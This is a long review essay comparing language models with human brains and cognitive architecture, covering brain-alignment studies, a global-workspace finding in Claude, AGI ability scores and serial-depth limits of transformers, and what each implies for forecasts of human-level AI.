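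Pinier and colleagues gave 25 people abstract reasoning puzzles. People saw rows of icons arranged in patterns such as ABBACDDC and chose the missing last icon, while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity each time their eyes settled on an icon. Eight open models attempted the same puzzles in words. People got 82% right, and the three largest models got between 75% and 82%. Tables of how similarly the models represented different patterns correlated with the matching tables for brains at 0.17 to 0.25, but none of these correlations was statistically significant.

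The eight models had all arrived at much the same table, and the researchers compared it with one averaged human table, so the eight correlations are close to a single result repeated eight times. This weakens the researchers' point that all eight were positive, and higher than those with brain activity recorded between puzzles or around the button press. With only eight patterns and 25 people, the test had little power, so a larger experiment could still find a real match.

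The best evidence outside ordinary language comes from creative thinking. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used fMRI scans of 170 people who had tried to think of original uses for everyday objects. They focused on the default mode network, a set of brain regions linked to imagination and idea generation, and gave the same instructions to models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. The match with this network was better for larger models (a correlation of 0.55) and for models that produced more original ideas (0.52). Neither relation appeared when people listed an object's typical properties, or in brain regions that control movement.

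These controls make a general artefact less likely. However, the result for size came from the activations at the last token of the instructions, while the result for originality came from the average over all tokens. Each relation was weaker under the other method, and such differences call for caution when researchers can choose among several analyses. The relations also weakened once the models began to write their answers, except within one family of similar models. So the clearest match is with how a model represents the request, before it has produced any ideas.

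### Whether matching signals mean a matching procedure

Even a large match in signals would not show that models and brains follow the same procedure. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) notes that several different designs correlate with brain activity, including older networks that process words one at a time and transformers that process a whole sentence at once. Researchers disagree about which fits best. If designs that follow different procedures all match brain activity, a match cannot show which one the brain uses. The paper suggests disturbing corresponding parts of a model and a brain and comparing what goes wrong.

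Researchers usually use regression to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity, which can miss features that only the model has. Suppose a brain area represents shape and colour, while a model represents shape, colour and some statistical quirk of its training images. A regression from the model to the brain can succeed without using the quirk, but a regression from the brain to the model will fail to predict it. In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Muzellec and Kar ran the test in both directions for vision and called the second "reverse predictivity". They found that models predicted neurons better than the neurons predicted the models, which suggests that the models represent a good deal that the recorded neurons do not.

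Their finding concerns images, so it may not apply to language. Raugel and colleagues did use brain recordings to predict the activity in language models' layers, after reducing each layer to 50 summary numbers. But sensors outside the head blur together signals from huge numbers of neurons, so a low score for this kind of prediction could mean either that the brain lacks some feature of the model or that the sensors cannot pick it up.

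Researchers dispute what a model called Centaur shows about the mind. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it in 2025 by training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than several models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. After the training, its internal activity also matched human brain activity more closely than before, although the added training data covered only behaviour. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

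Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) answer in *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* that this is an "ascription fallacy", which takes human-like results as proof of human-like mechanisms. They concentrate on an experiment in which people choose between two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On landing, the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. If a player finds treasure after one of the rare flights, a player who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to the rocket that usually goes to that planet. People mix the two strategies, and Centaur reproduces the mixture.

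Da Pelo and colleagues list what psychologists think people need for this task: learning from each result as it comes, combining the odds of each route with the value of each planet, and a small working memory. Centaur's weights don't change during the task, and it can look back over thousands of words, while people can hold three or four items in memory. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur 0.17 out of 1 for similarity of mechanism and 0.42 for overall cognitive plausibility. They also report that other language models, which had only looked up information about the task, predicted human choices about as well in some comparisons, and that models without Centaur's special training could closely match the brain scans.

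The scores depend on the critics' choices. When they varied their weightings by 30%, the overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. They gave Centaur no credit for combining routes and values because its design has no explicit part that does so, but a network can do this without a dedicated part, and checking would require examining its insides. Their comparisons with other models are a stronger objection, because if a model that never trained on these experiments does about as well, good predictions and matches with brain scans do not show that Centaur captured something special about human thought.

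Removing the match is a more direct way to test whether it matters. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to lose their brain alignment while keeping their ability to model text, alongside control models that kept the alignment. The models without it did worse on tests of linguistic skill across several combinations of model and dataset. In many cases, models trained to match the brain more closely did better than the originals. This evidence goes beyond correlation, as premise 3 requires. But removing what predicts the brain's response to a sentence probably also removes information about grammar and meaning that any language user needs. The tests also covered language, so they do not show that brain alignment helps with planning or science.

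### Whether the match grows with ability

If models came to resemble the brain more as they improved, a forecaster might try to use the remaining differences to estimate how far away human-level AI is. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether this resemblance grows during training. They measured eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points each as the models trained on 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with the brain's language network, a set of regions, mostly on the left side, that respond to language and hardly at all to arithmetic or music.

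The match stayed at its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the training text, and then levelled off. It rose along with the models' formal competence, or knowledge of the rules of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Their functional competence, or ability to use language to reason and apply knowledge of the world, kept improving long after the match had levelled off. The scores were still below the noise ceiling, so the ceiling does not explain the levelling off.

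This is a serious problem for using the match to gauge progress. Nearly everything that distinguishes a current model from a merely fluent one is functional competence, and the match stayed flat while that competence grew. The result makes sense if the language network deals mainly with language itself. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which distinguishes formal from functional competence, accepts that models and the language network correspond to some extent but does not claim a one-to-one match. A gauge of reasoning would have to use other brain regions, where the evidence so far consists of small studies such as those on pattern puzzles and creative uses.

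Studies disagree about how much the match with brain activity improves as models grow, but most find that the improvement slows. Antonello and colleagues (2023) found that predictions of fMRI responses improved steadily with the logarithm of model size, gaining about 15% in total as models grew 240-fold, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Raugel and colleagues found that the match in timing rose from an insignificant 0.44 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.96 in one with 12 billion weights, and had nearly levelled off among the largest models. Longer context also improved the match, but most of the gain came within the first 50 words.

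AlKhamissi and colleagues, by contrast, found that size did not reliably predict the match once they compared equal numbers of units from each model. Larger models have more activations per layer, which gives the regression more values to use, so researchers who ignore this can mistake a wider layer for a more brain-like one. This cannot fully explain the disagreement with Raugel and colleagues, who also reduced every layer to the same number of values. The two groups used different kinds of brain recording and ran the regression in opposite directions, which may explain the rest.

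In vision, the trend has partly reversed. *Scaling laws for task-optimized models of the primate visual ventral stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) found that as image models grew, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of people and monkeys, but their match with neural activity levelled off. Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported that the most accurate image classifiers had become worse at predicting neural activity in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain.

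Reading times also show models becoming less like people. Readers slow down at words they do not expect, so a model that predicts text the way people do should give those words a low probability. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that larger language models fit reading times worse than smaller ones. One reason is that large models have been trained on enough text to predict rare names and other words that still surprise a person. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar change during training, using reading times from 180 people. Up to about 2 billion tokens, the models' match with the brain rose together with their match to reading times. After that the relation weakened, and in larger models it became negative.

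Better performance can make a model resemble people less, because people make mistakes. In Pinier and colleagues' puzzles, the most accurate open model was right about 82% of the time, but its errors mostly fell on different patterns from people's (a correlation of 0.27). A version trained to reason step by step was less accurate, at 75%, but its errors were much more like people's (0.70). Three commercial models scored 99% or more, which leaves hardly any errors to compare.

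Training for different skills can also affect the match differently. In the creativity study, Ismayilzada and colleagues compared versions of one 8-billion-weight model. A version trained to be creative kept its match with the brain activity of people who gave original answers, while a version trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning had a negative match with that activity. Training on reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, so models could gain ability in one area while becoming less like the brain in another.

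All these studies used models whose internals outsiders can inspect, the largest with about 72 billion weights, so the results might not hold for the newest commercial systems. But on this evidence, a forecaster who extrapolated from the match with the language network would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, at a time when the models' measured abilities were rising fast.

### Why unlike systems might converge

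The simplest explanation for the match is that brains and models solve some of the same problems using some of the same information. Anything that predicts the next word well has to track grammar, who did what, and which words have similar meanings. Raugel and colleagues compare this with bats and birds, which evolved wings separately.

Huh and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in Pinier and colleagues). The name refers to Plato's view that the things people perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both depend on the same animal, so a good image model and a good language model should come to represent dogs in related ways. Models should also become more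 alike as they take on more tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Huh and colleagues found that language models with better scores were more similar to image models. But the similarity reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

The hypothesis fits the early rise in brain alignment well, but it fits the later plateau less easily, unless the brain's language network and the models share only the part of the problem that concerns language. It also does not explain why image models become worse at predicting the activity of neurons as they improve, if models and brains are approaching the same picture of the world. One possible explanation is that brains have limits that models lack. A person has to recognise a face in a fraction of a second on very little energy,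 and the best representation under those limits may differ from the best one without them.

If the hypothesis is right, models could reach representations similar to those of humans from text and images alone. That would make one supposed obstacle to human-level AI smaller, so a forecaster who believed that human concepts depend on having a living body or a particular evolutionary history would have reason to choose an earlier date.

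Others would have much less reason to change their estimates. If good performance forces a model towards brain-like representations, the match adds no evidence beyond the model's test scores. The hypothesis also describes where models are heading but not how fast, and it applies only to what the training data reveal. If text and images contain little about how to run a laboratory or calm a frightened patient, a model could converge completely on what they do contain and still lack those skills. Two systems can also represent a situation in the same way but use that representation differently, as two chess players can see the same position and choose different moves.

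Brain alignment would be more useful for forecasting if it predicted how much models would later improve. Researchers could test this by giving the same further training to pairs of models with equal test scores but different alignment, then checking whether the more brain-like model in each pair improved faster. The experiment that removed alignment comes closest to this test, but it compared the models' linguistic skill after the change and did not follow their later progress.

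## Do models have the working parts of human thought?

Psychologists divide human thought into components, such as short-term memory, long-term memory and the control of attention. This suggests a more detailed version of premise 4, the claim that whatever AI still lacks is small or easy to add. On this version, human thought needs a certain set of components and current models have most of them, so few remain and human-level AI is near. A forecaster who argues this way needs a list of components, a test of whether a model has each one, and some idea of how long the missing ones will take to add.

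### Adding parts to a language model

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, gave the clearest version of the argument in 2023. He compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language but no ability to pursue goals, no memory for events and no senses. The additions he proposed included episodic memory, which is memory for particular past events, and executive function, which is how the brain directs its own processing, for instance by choosing a goal, keeping to it and noticing that an attempt has failed.

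Programmers had just built crude versions of both planning and memory. In AutoGPT, a program built around a language model, the user typed a goal and a script asked the model to split it into smaller ones. The model chose an action, such as a web search. The script then called the model again to judge whether the action had worked, and either retried or moved on. For memory, the program saved its earlier steps as text, searched them for passages close in meaning to the current situation, and pasted those into the model's input.

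Herd expected the parts to strengthen one another. If such a system fails to order a hairbrush from a website, executive function can identify the failed step, and searching memory for that step may turn up a successful order on a similar site. Herd thought the first versions would be easy to extend and did not expect long delays, so this route could shorten timelines. He declined to give dates, and he allowed that larger models might overtake the approach.

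Agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, did become a major part of the industry. *2026*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, credits two methods. The first is close to what Herd described. It is a "harness" of ordinary software around the model that compensates for its weaknesses, for example by condensing a long record of work or passing notes from one stage to the next. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to stay on track for longer, so some of the executive function that Herd wanted to put in a script ended up inside the model.

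Memory advanced less. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott still described models as having a kind of amnesia, because each session starts afresh. They wrote that a model able to take in a very long text can imitate long-term memory for a while, but not over weeks or months.

AutoGPT had both of the parts Herd names in 2023, yet it could do little more than search the web, do some simple reasoning, and write text or faulty code. It often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, and Herd compared it to people with damage to the front of the brain. A part can be present but far too weak, so a forecaster who checks only whether it is present will underestimate the work that remains.

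### A shared workspace inside the model

The most detailed evidence that a model has one of the mind's parts concerns a global workspace, which nobody built into the model. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain runs specialised processes for vision, language or movement in parallel, largely in isolation and without awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a small shared store that all these processes can read. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

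In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude. People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers searched for internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Call this vector hₗ(t) at layer l and position t. A small change to it alters the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives, to a first approximation, how much each entry of a final vector changes with each entry of the earlier vector. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over a thousand texts:

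Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word. To read the model's activity at layer l, the researchers multiply hₗ(t) by Jₗ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token. This method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words.

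Each word has its own pattern of activity, and only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once. The "J-space" is the set of states formed by adding together a small number of these patterns. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of strongly active words are mostly noise. In the middle layers, they often contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output, such as "ERROR" when Claude reads a program with a bug that nobody has pointed out.

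The researchers then tested whether the J-space has five properties that psychologists associate with conscious thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the experiments:

- Report: the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The J-space contained "soccer", and Claude said soccer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said rugby.
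- Control: they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space, while the written output was just the sentence.
- Reasoning: asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space on the way. With "ant" in its place, Claude answered 6.
- Flexible use: replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, all in the right way.
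- Selectivity: Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude now called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage it went on in fluent Spanish.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote summaries and rhyming verse worse than a much smaller, intact model did.

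The first of the five properties follows almost directly from the method, because the lens picks out patterns that lead to words. The discovery is that these patterns also have the other four. The replacements are stronger evidence than the deletion experiment, since any damage might hurt hard tasks first. General damage would not change Claude's answer from 8 to exactly 6. The researchers also tested what the J-space does, so the case does not rest on the name "workspace". Engineers did not copy the J-space from the brain, since it emerged during training.

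### Where the likeness to the brain ends

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had developed the theory's account of how brain cells form the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark. They accept that the J-space, like the brain's workspace, has limited capacity, connects unusually widely to the rest of the network, and uses one representation for many tasks. They also accept that it handles deliberate reasoning while automatic processes go on outside it.

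They suggested further tests, and Anthropic ran some of them. In one, Claude read about a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. One task was to name the country this implied, and the other was to name a different country. Deleting "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the first task but made Claude fail about five times as often at the second. People also need deliberate control to hold back an obvious answer, and that control depends on the front of the brain.

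The commentary describes the differences in just as much detail. When a stimulus reaches awareness in the brain, activity surges across many regions after about a quarter of a second, while the activity from a weaker stimulus quickly dies away. Dehaene and Naccache call this surge ignition and think Anthropic has not yet fully demonstrated it, though later analyses found that the J-space soon settles on one interpretation when the input is ambiguous. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, about 25 active concepts compared with three or four items, but many of the 25 are aspects of the same thing. A later count found about six coherent ideas.

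Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active even without outside input. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass and only responds to input, though Dehaene and Naccache grant that successive layers, and the text the model writes, can serve part of the same function. Claude also lacks a body, and it has no episodic memory because a conversation doesn't change its weights.

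Dehaene and Naccache are not neutral, because the result supports their own theory and Dehaene acknowledges using a Claude model to help with the first draft. But they are unusually well qualified to say what the theory requires, and the tests they propose could still show that they are wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space does much of what a workspace does. They say that models do not reproduce the full architecture the theory attributes to the brain. Dehaene and Naccache do not use the result to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Anthropic presents the J-space mainly as a way to read a model's unspoken reasoning and catch misbehaviour.

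Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, had its J-space before anyone found it, so its test scores already included whatever the J-space contributes. For most forecasters, then, those scores account for much of what the discovery implies about when human-level AI will arrive. The discovery should matter more to someone who believed that flexible reasoning needs a workspace and that a workspace needs the brain's loops, and who therefore expected transformers to stall. The experiments are strong evidence that a workspace doesn't need those loops, which removes a reason to expect a long delay.

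### Fast and slow thought

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into System 1, which is quick, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. Many people compare an ordinary language model to System 1 and a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, to System 2. If the comparison is right, AI now has both kinds of thinking.

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) defends the first half of this comparison. Intuition and language models both work by association, rely on statistical patterns and similarity, and learn from a lot of repeated experience. They also make similar mistakes. In one experiment he cites, a model reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable, as people do. In another, a model had to work out what someone falsely believed, and it was right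 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people.

Sun thinks a language model is not enough by itself, because people also have explicit processes, which manipulate symbols by precise rules, and a complete system needs a separate component for them. His version of the theory does not define System 2 by its speed. A chain of thought is slow and goes step by step, but the same network produces every token, so by his criteria a reasoning model need not have a System 2.

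In 2024 Sun judged that language models could not yet do rigorous logical reasoning, though he left open whether larger ones might. He recalled that Hubert Dreyfus had expected that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, and that brute computing power proved him wrong. Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems is difficult to explain as intuition alone, so models have gained the ability to reason without a separate component for it. Sun argues that such a component would still be worth having because people could inspect and control it more easily, but this doesn't imply that human-level performance requires one.

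The J-space also suggests that the two-part comparison is too simple. In the spider example, Claude took an intermediate step within a single forward pass, before writing anything. So the part that people compare to System 1 already has its own division between automatic and deliberate processing, although one pass has room for only a limited number of serial steps.

### Scoring AI on human abilities

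The most systematic list of the parts of human thought comes from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to more than a century of data from mental tests. The list excludes physical skills and has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The researchers adapted human tests to measure these abilities in AI.

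| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

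GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, but few for images and none for sound. It recalled facts fluently but got no marks for avoiding invented ones. The storage tests include remembering a person's name from the day before and keeping to a new format agreed earlier in the week, and neither model got any marks on them.

As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for these two models, so newer systems have no comparable total. Results on individual tests suggest that some of the gaps have narrowed. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule. In July 2026, however, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version.

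The advantage of a fixed list is that nobody can shorten it after seeing what a model does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this advantage, but objects that it leaves open whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it. The definition does not require a system to act on its own, so a system with a high score might still be unable to hold down a job.

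The list may also be incomplete for machines. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It can detect only abilities in which people differ. An ability that all healthy adults have equally would not appear as a factor, even if it is essential and models lack it.

### Why the last part may take longest

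Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% around September 2028.

But none of those 30 points came from long-term memory storage. A model with full marks for the other nine abilities and none for storage would score 90%, which is below Khoja's threshold. His date therefore depends on progress in storage, where the scores show no trend to extrapolate.

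Khoja and Hiscott sort advances by difficulty into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They expect ordinary work to close every gap except memory storage. They can point to progress in spatial reasoning, where GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a test called SPACE in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. Their case is weaker for judging whether events in a video are physically possible, because the best models did only slightly better than chance.

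They think one standard breakthrough may be enough for storage, because the leading companies are working on it and already have ideas, such as changing a model's weights while it is in use. This is an informed guess by people close to the field. The zero for storage is a good reason to spread the probabilities for AGI's arrival over more years than the overall score would suggest. The essay *Continual Learning* goes too far when it concludes from the same zero that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, since a forecaster can be very unsure about a date and still give probabilities.

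How many parts are missing also depends on who writes the list, so a claim that few remain means little without that list. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, start from a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own input, and find three gaps. The first is a close link between prediction and action. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, they argue, but it has never pressed one and so understands softness only superficially. The second is a layered structure that builds complex things out of simpler ones, and the third is episodic memory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave touch and movement out of their definition, so the first gap would not lower a model's score on their test.

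Herd, Dehaene and Naccache, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues nevertheless all found that models lack lasting memory of their own experience, though they worked from different theories. This agreement is better evidence of a real gap than any single list. Whether the gap delays human-level AI depends on how well written notes can replace such a memory, which Brockman regards as a detail.

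Rafael Harth argued in 2025 that human-level AI was unlikely within ten years. He divided intelligence into quick, learned processing, at which language models excel, and sequential reasoning, in which each thought builds on earlier ones. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had improved at sequential reasoning, but mostly on problems whose steps can be checked. Harth thought they were still poor at judging which thoughts to pursue without such a check.

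One reply comes from Khoja and Hiscott, who found that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when given the puzzles as text, and then did better than most people. This suggests that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of perception. But such puzzles have definite answers, so they do not test the kind of judgement Harth had in mind.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test of his view. Solving an open problem requires choosing among many approaches long before there is a proof to check, and a model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the fluid-flow problem. The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less informative, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and may have supplied the judgement himself. Harth could answer that his argument predicts the fastest progress in mathematics, since training can reward correct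 proofs. Success in work without a clear check, such as deciding which research questions are worth years of effort, would count more heavily against Harth, whose ten years run until 2035.

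## How do serial and parallel computation compare in brains and models?

The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding workers can't speed up such a sequence, though it can speed up work that splits into independent parts, such as painting a fence. Brains and language models both do a great deal of work in parallel, and both seem to need long sequences of steps for hard problems. Researchers based a prediction about AI on this shared parallelism before they had the test results to check it.

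### The 100-step rule

In the early 1980s, most theories of the mind were modelled on the ordinary computer, which carries out instructions one at a time. In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard proposed massively parallel models instead, partly because neurons are slow. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a picture or understand a word within a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in a row, so most of the computation has to happen in parallel. This became known as the 100-step rule.

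Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the rule to exclude any conventional computer program as a model of quick thought, since such a program would be many orders of magnitude too slow if it ran on parts as slow as neurons. Feldman (1984) had expressed deep doubts about theories that depend on central control or manipulating symbols in an earlier abstract, *Computational Constraints from Biology*. The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, pointed out that computer parts work about a million times faster than neurons, and concluded that the brain makes up for its slow parts by having billions of them work together.

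The rule limits the number of sequential steps but not the total amount of computation, which can be enormous when billions of neurons work in parallel for 100 steps. It applies only to things people do quickly, so it does not imply that anyone could prove a theorem in 100 steps.

### Sutskever's ten-layer argument

Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, extended the 100-step rule from brains to machines by assuming that an artificial unit can do roughly what a neuron does. The argument appears in Guerzhoy's *Overview* (2016), a set of lecture slides credited to Sutskever. Neurons fire at most 100 times a second, and people can do simple perceptual tasks in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most ten firings in a row. If each layer of a network can do the work of one firing, a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

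Sutskever told Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015) that this belief had motivated his work on image recognition with Alex Krizhevsky. Their 2012 network, AlexNet, had eight layers of adjustable weights. In a contest to name the objects in photographs, with five guesses allowed, it got about 15% wrong, and the next best entry got 26% wrong. By 2015 a 152-layer network got less than 4% wrong, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task.

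The best networks soon used many more than ten layers. But in 2021 *Non-deep Networks*, by Ankit Goyal and colleagues, described a network with only 12 layers that was about as accurate as much deeper ones. It managed this by running several branches side by side. Sutskever's figure of ten layers was a good estimate of the depth the task requires, although engineers first solved it with more.

His argument from slow neurons is evidence only about whether some setting of a model's weights can solve a problem. In the interview, he separated that question from the work of finding the setting, which takes data and training. The lecture slides accordingly make success conditional on a large enough network, enough labelled examples and a large enough budget for chips.

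Sutskever returned to the argument in a December 2024 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS. He said it depended on believing that artificial and biological neurons are similar enough, and that he had chosen ten layers because that was what researchers could train at the time. In a passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he linked what the brain does in a tenth of a second to intuition, which he thought deep learning had largely been copying. He described reasoning as different from intuition and said models were showing early signs of it.

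### How much one neuron computes

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A neuron does more, because its inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that can process signals before they reach the cell body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict how strongly a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, responds to its inputs. The first layer represents the dendrites and the second the cell body.

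David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set a harder test in 2021, in a study reprinted in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a pyramidal neuron simulated in detail on a computer. A good match required five to eight layers. Most of this depth was needed because of the shape of the dendrites together with NMDA receptors. These molecules at the synapse let in more current when the voltage around them is already high, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen one another.

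If imitating one neuron takes five to eight layers, ten firings in a row correspond to 50 to 80 layers instead of ten. This is probably too high for most purposes, because the brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Just as it takes many artificial units to imitate a neuron, it would probably take many neurons to reproduce the precise arithmetic of one artificial unit. The correction no longer matters much in practice, since GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020.

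Sutskever's argument also leaves out the feedback loops in the cortex. A loop lets the same neurons work on a problem several times, but it doesn't fit more steps into the same amount of time. A network without loops can reproduce ten steps around a loop with ten layers.

Experiments on vision support this reasoning. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues looked for photographs that monkeys recognised well but ordinary image networks did not. The information needed to name the object appeared in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these photographs than for easier ones, which suggests that the brain processed them further through feedback loops. Ordinary networks predicted this late activity poorly. Very deep networks and shallower networks with loops predicted it better, so extra layers seem able to substitute for feedback over such short times.

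Feedback also makes it unclear which part of the brain to count as a layer. Researchers often match a whole cortical area to one layer of a network, which *The neuroscience of transformers* calls a drastic simplification. It proposes that one artificial layer corresponds to a module made of several sheets of cortical cells and the loops between them. On that view, a single layer may do the work of several neural steps, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction from the study of single neurons. The figure of ten layers is therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

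### The fixed depth of one forward pass

A transformer with 96 layers applies all 96 to every token, whether the question is trivial or very hard. It can't run extra layers before producing the next token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the implications of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022).

Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth stays constant as the input gets longer, their gates can also take majority votes, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer running a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the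 logarithm of the input's length. They attribute this limit to how easily the transformer's design runs in parallel, and expect similar limits for any other design that is as easy to run in parallel.

An example shows what the theorem excludes. Suppose five cups on a table change places 1,000 times. Someone working out where each cup ends up by following a list of the moves needs 1,000 steps. A team could do it faster by combining moves one and two into a single rearrangement while others combine moves three and four, and so on down the list. They would then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement was left, which would take ten rounds in total. A list of a million moves would take 20 rounds. If there is no quicker method, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

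The limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. If each layer could do one round, 96 layers could handle a list of 2⁹⁶ moves, far longer than any text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can solve such problems. The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, while real models only receive inputs of limited length. None of this shows whether training would lead a model to the team's method.

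*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of a skill depends on a tree of earlier skills. It is still not known whether this problem lies outside TC⁰. A proof that it does would show that one pass of a transformer cannot solve it in general.

### How a chain of thought adds depth

Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass reached in its last layer. A chain of T tokens through L layers can therefore have a serial depth of up to T × L. In the cup problem, a model can write down the arrangement after each move, so each pass has to work out only one move. The list can be as long as the model's memory for text allows.

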